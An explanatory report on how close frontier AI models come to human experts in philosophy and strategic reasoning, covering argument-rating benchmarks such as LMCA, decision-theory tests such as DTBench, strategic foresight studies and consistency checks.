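# How close AI systems are to human experts in philosophy and strategic reasoning

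## What human level means in philosophy and strategy

People seldom settle questions in philosophy or strategy by calculation or experiment. Philosophers argue about what knowledge is or how people should act. Strategists in business and government decide what to do while their rivals are deciding too. In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared how well frontier models (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) do this kind of work with how well students, academics, managers and forecasters do it.

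How close the models have come to human experts depends on the task. The strongest models assess arguments nearly as well as trained raters, and several models have beaten experienced managers at ranking new ventures by their chances of success. They are less dependable at producing original arguments or plans, and there is very little evidence on whether they can choose a question or an aim worth pursuing. In philosophy, they are still clearly behind the best people. In October 2026, the Cambridge philosopher and computer scientist David Strohmaier could not point to any well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem in *AI for Philosophy*, although he expects AI to drive a large part of the discipline.

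### Conceptual questions, checkable questions and strategic reasoning

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a *conceptual question* as one that people can make progress on by argument, even though nobody can realistically get at a correct answer and there is no agreed method for settling it. One of its examples is whether utilitarianism, roughly the theory that the right act is the one that brings about the most well-being, is the best moral theory. A *checkable question* is one that proof, calculation, experiment or waiting will answer. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement bearing on how prime numbers are distributed, is checkable because a proof would settle it. AI has moved fastest on checkable questions. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that a single OpenAI release contained 337 results on open mathematics problems.

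Many topics mix conceptual questions with checkable ones. In voting theory, deciding which properties a fair voting rule should have is a conceptual question, but we can check whether a given list of properties is contradictory.

Since nobody can mark the answer to a conceptual question right or wrong, researchers usually mark the arguments. Cooper and colleagues think this is easier, and they point out that both sides of a large philosophical debate often acknowledge the same arguments as important, although few such debates have ever ended. For example, a reader can judge the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The objection has force against an unqualified statement of the theory, and almost none against someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

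*Strategic reasoning* is choosing a course of action under uncertainty when results come late and other agents respond. For example, a company considering price cuts to keep a newcomer out of its market has to allow for the newcomer cutting prices too, and it may take years to learn which of them judged better. A government considering sanctions against a neighbour faces the same kind of problem, since the neighbour may give way, retaliate or find other trading partners.

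Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied a narrower ability, *strategic foresight*, which is judging correctly which plan or venture will succeed before the outcome is known. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Researchers can eventually check foresight by seeing whether a venture raised its money, but they usually cannot check whether a different decision would have served a company or government better, because nobody can go back and try it.

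### Three tasks and four groups of people

People who call an AI system "human-level" in philosophy or strategy may be referring to any of three tasks. The first is judging how good an existing argument or plan is. The second is producing a new one that stands up to specialists' scrutiny. The third is choosing which question deserves a philosopher's time, or which aim a firm or state should pursue.

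People can have one of these abilities without another. Plenty of careful referees, for example, write unremarkable papers. The same seems to be true of models. Strohmaier agrees with sceptics that a model asked for a philosophy paper tends to dwell on technical, minor points, or needs so much guidance that its help is of doubtful value. But he thinks existing systems could formalise published theories and search for counterexamples on a scale no human could match.

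Producing good work on a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem, and a recent study of AI research tested only the first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human researchers eight research problems, such as curating training data for a language model. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is a strong result about designing experiments, but it doesn't show whether the model would have picked those problems, because Jaffe and Sherburn fixed them in advance. They count picking interesting problems as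 a separate part of research skill.

In philosophy, choosing problems may be a larger part of the work than solving them. In *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("On the automation of philosophy"), a commentary for Estonian public radio, Laas argues that raising problems has mattered as much in the history of philosophy as solving them, and gives the example of Socrates questioning people in the marketplace. Laas accepts that language models may raise problems within the limits of their training data, but leaves open whether one could found a new school of thought.

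The word "human" needs the same care. Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed giving a system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. Their sample would represent all adults with at least a secondary education. That suits memory or attention. It says little about philosophy, where most such adults have had no training, so comparisons in this field need narrower groups:

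- Undergraduates have taken courses in the subject and can write a competent essay on a question that a teacher sets.
- Doctoral students know one part of the literature well and often serve as expert raters in studies of AI.
- Working professionals publish philosophy, manage companies, or analyse policy for a living.
- The best in a field produce the work that other professionals study. They are few and hard to recruit, and a test that takes the best of two or three attempts has not reached them.

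A more expert group does not always score higher. In the venture tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues, the strongest human evaluator, from a pool of 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, put roughly 60% of venture pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best model got 79% right. It clearly beat working professionals, but professionals do not do very well at this task, and the result does not show how the model would fare against the few investors with the best records.

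The claim "AI matches humans" can be true for one task and false for another, even within a single study. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested models on moral reasoning in two experiments. In the first, which used structured tasks, the models did about as well as the human participants. The second used new cases, included professional philosophers alongside lay people, and required everyone to identify the morally important features themselves. The models fell significantly short in this experiment, although they still reasoned well when given those features. To the researchers' surprise, the philosophers did no better than the lay participants on any measure.

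### Why these subjects are hard to test

Experts disagree, even about small questions. For *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged whether 60 proposed counterexamples refuted the definitions they targeted. One definition held that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child that the child had left the milk out again. Three raters accepted the counterexample, one thought the remark was an accusation that the definition covered, and one found the definition ambiguous. Across all 60 items, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 57% to 78%.

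Researchers then use those verdicts as the reference answers for grading a model. Unlike the key to a mathematics test, which is almost always right, the key to a philosophy test is an average of a few people's opinions on a particular day, including their mistakes and their different readings of the same sentence.

Strategic judgment is hard to evaluate because, as Csaszar and colleagues note, decision makers act on assessments that nobody can validate until long after the choice. Testing a model on old decisions does not solve this, since the outcomes may be in its training data and its answers may reflect recall rather than judgment. A *prospective test*, which uses events that have not yet happened, avoids that problem, but such tests are slow and favour questions that resolve within weeks over the ones that matter most to a government or a board.

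The standard for human-level philosophy can also change while researchers are measuring AI against it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they grew familiar with generative AI and recognised its formal competence, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed the standard to exclude AI, or they may have learned what really separates philosophical thinking from formal competence. Sixteen people are too few to settle which, but the shift is a good reason for researchers to choose the task and the human comparison group before they see any scores.

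### Correlation, agreement and ceiling

Most tests that use expert ratings report a *correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means one set rises exactly as the other falls.

To see how to read such numbers, suppose two experts and a model each rate five arguments from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Suppose also that we know each argument's true merit, which we never do in practice.

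| Argument | True merit | Expert A | Expert B | Experts' average | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

When two raters each use every score from 1 to 5 once, the correlation between their scores is 1 minus one-twentieth of the sum of the squared differences on each argument. Experts A and B differ by one point on four arguments, so their correlation is 1 - 4/20 = 0.8. This is one measure of *inter-rater agreement*, which is how closely independent experts agree when rating the same items.

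The *ceiling* is the score a perfect answerer could expect, given the errors and disagreement in the reference answers. Someone who gave every argument its true merit would correlate at 0.95 with the experts' average, because the average contains both experts' mistakes. The model's 0.79 should therefore be compared with 0.95, not 1. In a real test the true merits are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the experts' disagreement. If the experts are equally good and make independent errors, the ceiling against the average of two of them is the square root of 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them. With r at 0.8, the estimate is 0.94, close to the true figure.

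The LMCA benchmark is a collection of expert-rated critiques of short philosophical and strategic texts. A model's score is its correlation with the average expert rating, multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's creators put the ceiling at around 85.

The assumption that errors are independent is somewhat doubtful. The invented model repeats expert A's mistake of ranking argument 2 above argument 1 and expert B's mistake of ranking argument 5 above argument 4, and adds a mistake of its own. It correlates at 0.8 with expert A, as expert B does, so one could truthfully report that it agrees with an expert as well as another expert does. But its correlation with the true merits is only 0.6, against 0.9 for each expert. A model that has learned from writing by people who think like the raters could also score well by sharing the raters'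 mistakes.

Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, since a rater can add a point to every score without changing the correlation. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted roughly twice as many counterexamples as the average human rater, even though it agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with one another.

For yes-or-no verdicts like those, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. The two people who agreed most often in Drucker and Mahowald's study gave the same answer on 78% of items. But because each rejected most counterexamples, they would have agreed on about 67% by chance, so their kappa was only about a third. Across all ten pairs, kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, which is low for a test whose human answers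 are supposed to serve as the key.

### Which models the studies tested

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Gemini 4 is very new. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a paper on telling human from AI authors, cites Google's documentation for two versions, one from October and one from November.

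Most published comparisons with human experts used earlier models. The venture tournament, published in February 2026, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, and the most capable model Drucker and Mahowald tested was Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may have reduced or overcome the weaknesses found in these studies, and they probably still succeed where the earlier models did.

How fast such results go out of date depends on what one measures. On Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, where feedback is quick, the main measure is the computing time the expert standard needs to reach a given score, divided by the time a model needs. For frontier models, that ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of the computing time used, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023. For conceptual questions, the best guide is the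 Conceptual Reasoning Index, a weighted score built from three benchmarks. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) found that scores on the index rose roughly linearly from late 2024 to August 2026, with no sign of flattening.

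## Judging arguments against expert ratings

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the most detailed test of how well models judge philosophical arguments. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built it and rated critiques of a set of texts by hand. Models rate the same critiques without seeing the human scores. According to Cooper and colleagues, the dataset held 560 texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 human ratings by August 2026. Most of the published checks apply to an earlier version, described in the 2025 paper that explains the method, which had 442 texts, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings.

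### How the rating works

The benchmark calls each text a *position*, which can be anything from a one-line claim to an essay of many pages. In the 2025 version, 168 positions came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from philosophy coursework that volunteers supplied. Models wrote most of another 68. The subjects include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI.

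Each position has one or more *critiques*, which try to refute it. Following a rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote, raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the proportion of the critique's own statements that are true.
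- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share of the critique that adds nothing to its argument.
- Single issue is whether the critique sticks to one objection.
- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality measures the share of a position's probability that depends on the claims a critique attacks. Suppose a position claims that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because without X the probability of Z falls by a third, from 75% to 50%. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1. Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of confidence that a reader convinced by the position should give up.

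The raters trust the product of centrality and strength more than either number alone. One position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets them vote honestly without thinking strategically. The critique's counterexample is a voter who likes candidates A and B almost equally and detests C. If this voter is confident that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, the best choice is to vote for A alone, which is a strategic decision. Emery Cooper gave the critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They disagreed about whether it did moderate damage to a fairly important claim or heavy damage to a less important one, but their products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave an overall score of 0.35.

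To set the overall score, raters start with the product and adjust it for insight, clarity and mistakes. Good writing and an original point might lift a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. A complete refutation might get only 0.5 if vague, error-filled prose makes it hard to find.

Raters can judge a critique's strength without knowing whether the position it attacks is true, because they are judging how much it should sway someone who believed that position. A critique gets no credit for reporting that most philosophers reject the view, or for disagreeing without giving a reason. In one exercise, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely about how strong the critique was.

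Some ratings still depend on the rater's own opinions. If a position rests on the claim that God exists and the critique simply denies it, the rater has to take a side. Appeals to intuition cause similar trouble. One position is that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. According to the critique, it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 overall, while the three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters were still far apart after discussing it.

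### Aunt Dahlia and the is/ought gap

Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that purely factual statements can never logically imply a moral one. One LMCA position claims to refute this with a short argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

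According to the position, both premises are factual, since premise 1 is about what somebody believes and premise 2 is about whether a set of beliefs is true. The conclusion is moral, and it follows from the premises.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another, aimed at premise 2, is that the argument works only if people really ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is itself a moral claim. Three raters scored both critiques. Cooper and colleagues also published the scores that Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, gave the critique of premise 1.

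| Score | Critique of premise 1: raters' average | Critique of premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2: raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.03 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.98 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because reporting a moral belief is different from holding one. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in this one, just as a historian can describe Roman ideas of duty without sharing them. The argument's moral content comes from premise 2, because accepting that all her beliefs are true means accepting every moral belief she has.

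Opus 4 nearly recognized this. In its reasoning, it described premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive", but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content and that this was a well-known fallacy. Many attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" do make this mistake, which may be why the model objected to it here. But the model never checked whether accepting premise 1 commits anyone to a moral view. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. When they showed models some rated examples beforehand, the models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some, but not all, of these mistakes.

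### What the models scored

The headline LMCA score uses only the overall ratings. According to Epoch AI, it is based on the Pearson correlation, which reflects the sizes of the ratings as well as their order, and each model runs at its highest reasoning setting.

Measuring the distance between the model's and the experts' ratings would be simpler, but it rewards caution. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a model gets 80% of them right. If it answers with 0s and 1s, its average squared error is 0.20. If it hedges and answers 0.2 and 0.8, the error falls to 0.16, although its judgment is no better. The effect was large in practice. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall score than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average of a little over 0.3.

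Their 2025 paper therefore ranked models by how often they put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the human ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 added almost nothing to a model's error, while preferring the critique of Aunt Dahlia's first premise to the critique of her second would have added nearly the maximum. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, followed by its o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o, from 2024, had an error of 0.146, and two of the smallest models did no better than random. Newer and larger models generally beat older and smaller ones from the same company.

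*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a later experiment that used the same measure. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050, and the small open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of about 0.100. The experiment used a different sample of critiques, so the difference between Opus 4.8's error and GPT-5's 0.080 is not a reliable measure of a year's progress. Still, Opus 4.8 is probably a better judge than GPT-5 was.

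The two experiments seem to give different results on whether reasoning helps, probably because the 2025 prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extended reasoning worked through the critique in their answers. In that experiment, switching on extended reasoning made little difference, lowering the error of Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raising that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. In the other experiment, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first.

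Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the best LMCA scores were still well below the estimated ceiling of about 85 on the 0-to-100 scale. Claude Opus 5 had the highest total on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6. LMCA makes up 60% of that index, and perfect marks on the other two benchmarks would have supplied only 40 points, so the model's LMCA score must have been at least about 56.

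A human expert's likely score matters more than the ceiling, which describes a perfect judge. If two raters are equally good and their errors are independent, a perfect judge's correlation with one of them is the square root of the raters' correlation with each other. A ceiling of 0.85 implies that two raters correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 squared), or somewhat lower because part of the answer key averages several people. On these assumptions, a second expert would score around 70, so a model could match an individual expert long before it reached 85. As of August 2026 the models had not done so, since people still agreed with one another much better than they agreed with models. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later.

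The benchmark can also test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position that already has several rated critiques, and a second model scores it after reading the rubric and the existing ratings. Cooper and colleagues say these scores are fairly accurate, but don't yet count them towards the index.

### One main rater from a small group

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version, and Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. There are 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques have a second one. Cooper was therefore the only rater for more than half of the critiques, and a high LMCA score partly means that a model agrees with Cooper.

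The raters first responded to this worry by having colleagues rate the same critiques separately. Cooper and colleagues then compared how far each colleague's ratings and GPT-5's ratings were from Cooper's first ratings. They measured distance as a weighted average of the differences across the rubric, with half the weight on the overall score.

| Second rater | Critiques rated by both | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
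|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Each colleague's ratings were between a fifth and a third closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were. That is decent evidence that Cooper's ratings reflect more than personal taste. GPT-5 was not very far behind, though, since the gaps ran from 0.045 to 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

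In a smaller exercise, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two others rated part of the set. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two people. Most had come from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. The raters' initial scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison somewhat favors the people, because the average is made up of their own revised ratings.

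Three disagreements stayed large, including the one about the person born without legs. Another was over a proposal for quotas to mix ethnic groups in every residential district, where the critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. The four raters' overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. They couldn't agree on how far a supporter of quotas would already have considered that right, and so on how much the critique would tell the supporter that was new.

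Double-checking also improved the key. On the 52 critiques, Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.123, and her double-checked ratings by 0.077. During the wider project, she also rechecked her biggest disagreements with the strongest model judges. This could pull the key towards the models' ratings, but the dataset keeps every original rating, and on the 52 critiques double-checking seemed to help far more than the models' scores did.

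None of these checks involved anyone outside the group of raters, who know one another, work on similar questions and wrote or learned the same rubric. Oesterheld has published on decision theory, but according to the release note *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the items in 2025 concerned decision theory or AI safety. For most items, then, the raters were careful general readers of philosophy and politics, who spent from a few minutes to more than half an hour on each critique.

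The raters' background could matter where a score depends on their view of the wider literature. For example, one position is that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view intuitive, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the raters didn't always agree on how much those objections should count. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Asking a few ethicists with no connection to the project to rate 50 critiques would be an easy way to find out.

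### Clues in the writing

Models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and a disproportionate number of those are weak. The team's long critiques are almost always strong and have a recognisable style. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on the dataset just by detecting such patterns.

Suppose models write half the critiques, with an average rating of 0.15, and people write the other half, with an average rating of 0.5. Also suppose that ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.25. A judge that could tell only whether a model or a person wrote each critique would correlate with the ratings at about 0.57. It would score 57, close to the minimum that Opus 5 must have reached.

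There is some evidence that models don't mark critiques down for being model-written, at least without training. The dataset isn't public, so most models have had no chance to learn that the model-written critiques in it tend to be bad. In one test sample from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B overrated bad critiques more often when a model had written them. Among critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, it gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones but only 10% of the human-written ones, possibly because the model-written prose was fluent and confident.

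Part of GPT-5's deficit in 2025 may also come from how the team chose critiques. They had models write many critiques, asked their best model judges to rate them, and kept some that the judges disagreed on and some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This makes the dataset harder for models than a random sample would be. It also biases the comparison with people against them, because the team didn't look for critiques that fool human raters.

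In the same experiment, researchers trained Qwen on a few hundred expert-rated critiques and tested it on others to see whether it would rely on style. The training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and the trained model no longer scored any of the very weak critiques 0.9 or higher. It kept its advantage over the original model on reworded test critiques. On Mandarin translations it did worse than the original model in two of five trials, but longer training in one of the trials cut its error almost equally in both languages, from 0.111 to 0.053 in English and from 0.098 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

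These results make it unlikely that the wording of the critiques explains the improvement. A clue that remains after rewording, such as the type of objection models tend to make, could still explain some of it. Since the training ratings come mostly from Cooper, the trained model may also have learned some of her preferences along with better judgment.

### Models as judges of other arguments

Research on other kinds of argument has also compared model judges with people, though the models and the standard of human judgment vary widely. In early studies, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM-2 could assess some aspects of an argument's quality, but GPT-3.5 ranked arguments less well than specialised programs trained for the task.

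Debate speeches are a harder test because a judge has to follow a case for several minutes. Some of the 23 models tested in 2025 agreed well with individual human raters on more than 600 speeches that many people had rated. Raters usually judge a speech as a whole, so agreement with them doesn't show that a model can find the flaw in a particular step, as the Aunt Dahlia example requires.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on steering how models compose arguments, compared a model judge with 288 people recruited online. Each person picked the better argument in 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50 pairs on one topic. The judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. The researchers also left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the judge agreed with everyone else. The judge had an 84% probability of doing at least as well as the person left out. But these people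 had no special training, and what persuades them may not be what a philosopher would call a good argument. Model judges are also known to favour longer texts, so the researchers controlled for length in their main analysis.

When a model and human experts rate an argument differently, it is hard to know who should settle the disagreement. In *BriefMe* (2025), a benchmark on writing legal briefs, a model judge and legal experts scored arguments from 1 to 5, and the experts agreed with one another only to a limited extent. One of the paper's authors, who had a relevant background, then rated how fair each score was. On completing arguments, the model's scores averaged 4.9 out of 5 for fairness, and the individual experts' averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3. On summarising arguments, the model averaged 4.6 and the experts between 2.4 and 4.2. These ratings are weak evidence that the model judged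 better, because they all came from one member of the team that built the judge. The model also wrote a justification for each score, and a fluent justification can make a score look fairer than it is.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026), the study with the most recent model, tested GPT-5.5 on research reports rather than philosophy. The model and experts compared pairs of reports that AI systems had written about their own experiments, with five experts judging each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%.

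A rough calculation suggests that GPT-5.5's 68% agreement with the experts is close to the ceiling. If each expert independently picks the better report with probability p, two experts agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². This equals 0.58 when p is 0.7, and even a perfect judge would then agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been nearly perfect on these pairs, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 80%.

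## Decision theory, consistency and argument reconstruction

Some philosophical skills can be tested with questions that have checkable answers. Philosophers disagree about which theory of rational choice is correct, but they can work out what each theory recommends in a particular case. They can also check whether someone's beliefs contradict one another, and whether a summary of an argument has the right premises and conclusion. Tests of these skills depend much less on raters' opinions than LMCA does.

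### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

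*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) counts only what your choice can bring about. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in either case, so CDT recommends taking both.

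A *Newcomb-like problem* is a decision in which your choice is evidence about what a predictor or a similar agent has done. Such problems are rare for people but could become common for AI systems. For example, if two companies use the same model to negotiate with each other, each copy has good reason to expect the other to reason as it does.

### DTBench

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) is a multiple-choice test on Newcomb-like problems. Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked the answers. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the 537 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40% on these, and a perfect answerer should score close to 100%.

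An invented question shows the kind of reasoning involved. Two near-copies of a model play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cares only about its own points. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whichever choice one copy makes, the other has an 80% chance of making the same one. What do the two theories recommend?

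| Your choice | Points if the copy matches (80%) | Points if the copy differs (20%) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |

EDT recommends cooperating, and would do so whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. CDT recommends defecting regardless of that chance, because defecting earns one more point whatever the other copy does.

Small changes in wording can reverse the answer. Suppose the question says that both copies are set to defect, and that if you switch to cooperating there is a 60% chance that the other copy switches too. Cooperating is worth 1.2 points and defecting 1, so EDT recommends cooperating. But if 60% is the chance of a match, as in the original question, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8, so EDT recommends defecting. A model that can state both theories correctly can still get this wrong if it misinterprets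 the percentage.

Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026. That leaves about eight mistakes in 407 questions, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. (When Fable 5 refused a question, the researchers used Claude Opus 5's answer instead, so a few of the correct answers may belong to Opus 5.)

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker, as CDT does. Each pattern follows a theory that serious philosophers hold, so neither is an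 error.

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when the similarity score was 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. That is hard to defend on either theory, although the researchers took only ten samples of each decision. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also responded to similarity scores based on coin tosses or die rolls. Matching coin tosses are no evidence about how either player will play, so even EDT gives no reason to cooperate. These are small, fast models, and Fable 5 may well avoid such mistakes, but we can't confirm this from a multiple-choice score.

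### Why the attitude questions have no score

The other 130 DTBench questions ask for a model's own view, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues don't score these answers, because that would mean deciding which theory is right. They only record how often the answers match EDT.

More capable models tend to favour EDT. Kundu and colleagues note that Oesterheld's team first found this trend and that Anthropic saw it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7. The trend is weak evidence that EDT is true. Stronger models may understand the arguments better, but may also have absorbed more of the online discussion about copies and predictors, where EDT and similar theories are popular.

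An attitude question can also measure something other than a model's attitude to decision theory. Cooper gives an example from a set of such questions, in which an AI assistant notices that its user's program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the user. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who thinks CDT is mistaken could also believe that the assistant has no duty to mention it.

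Leaving out questions like that one, Cooper found 17 on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. One resembled the Smoking Lesion, a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. The usual reply, called the tickle defence, is that anyone who has noticed the urge already has this evidence, so smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. The answer alone doesn't show whether it considered the tickle defence and rejected it or never thought of it.

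### Consistency between copies

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. Cooper and colleagues ask separate copies of the same model related questions, then check the answers against a logical rule. For example, a claim can't be less probable than the same claim combined with another one, because the first claim is true whenever both are.

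Suppose one copy of a model gives a 60% chance that fish feel pain, and another copy gives a 65% chance that fish feel pain and fishing for sport is wrong. A trader who could bet with the model at these odds would be sure to make money. The trader would sell it a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if both claims are true, and buy from it, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if fish feel pain. This leaves the trader 5 cents ahead. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel. If only the first is true, the trader gains another dollar. If fish feel no pain, neither ticket pays.

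Using separate copies matters because a model given both questions could adjust its second number to fit its first and look consistent without having a stable view.

Models wrote close to 14,000 of these consistency checks, covering 18 types of rule, and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards a model's score. Some checks ask for preferences instead of probabilities. A typical requirement is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X.

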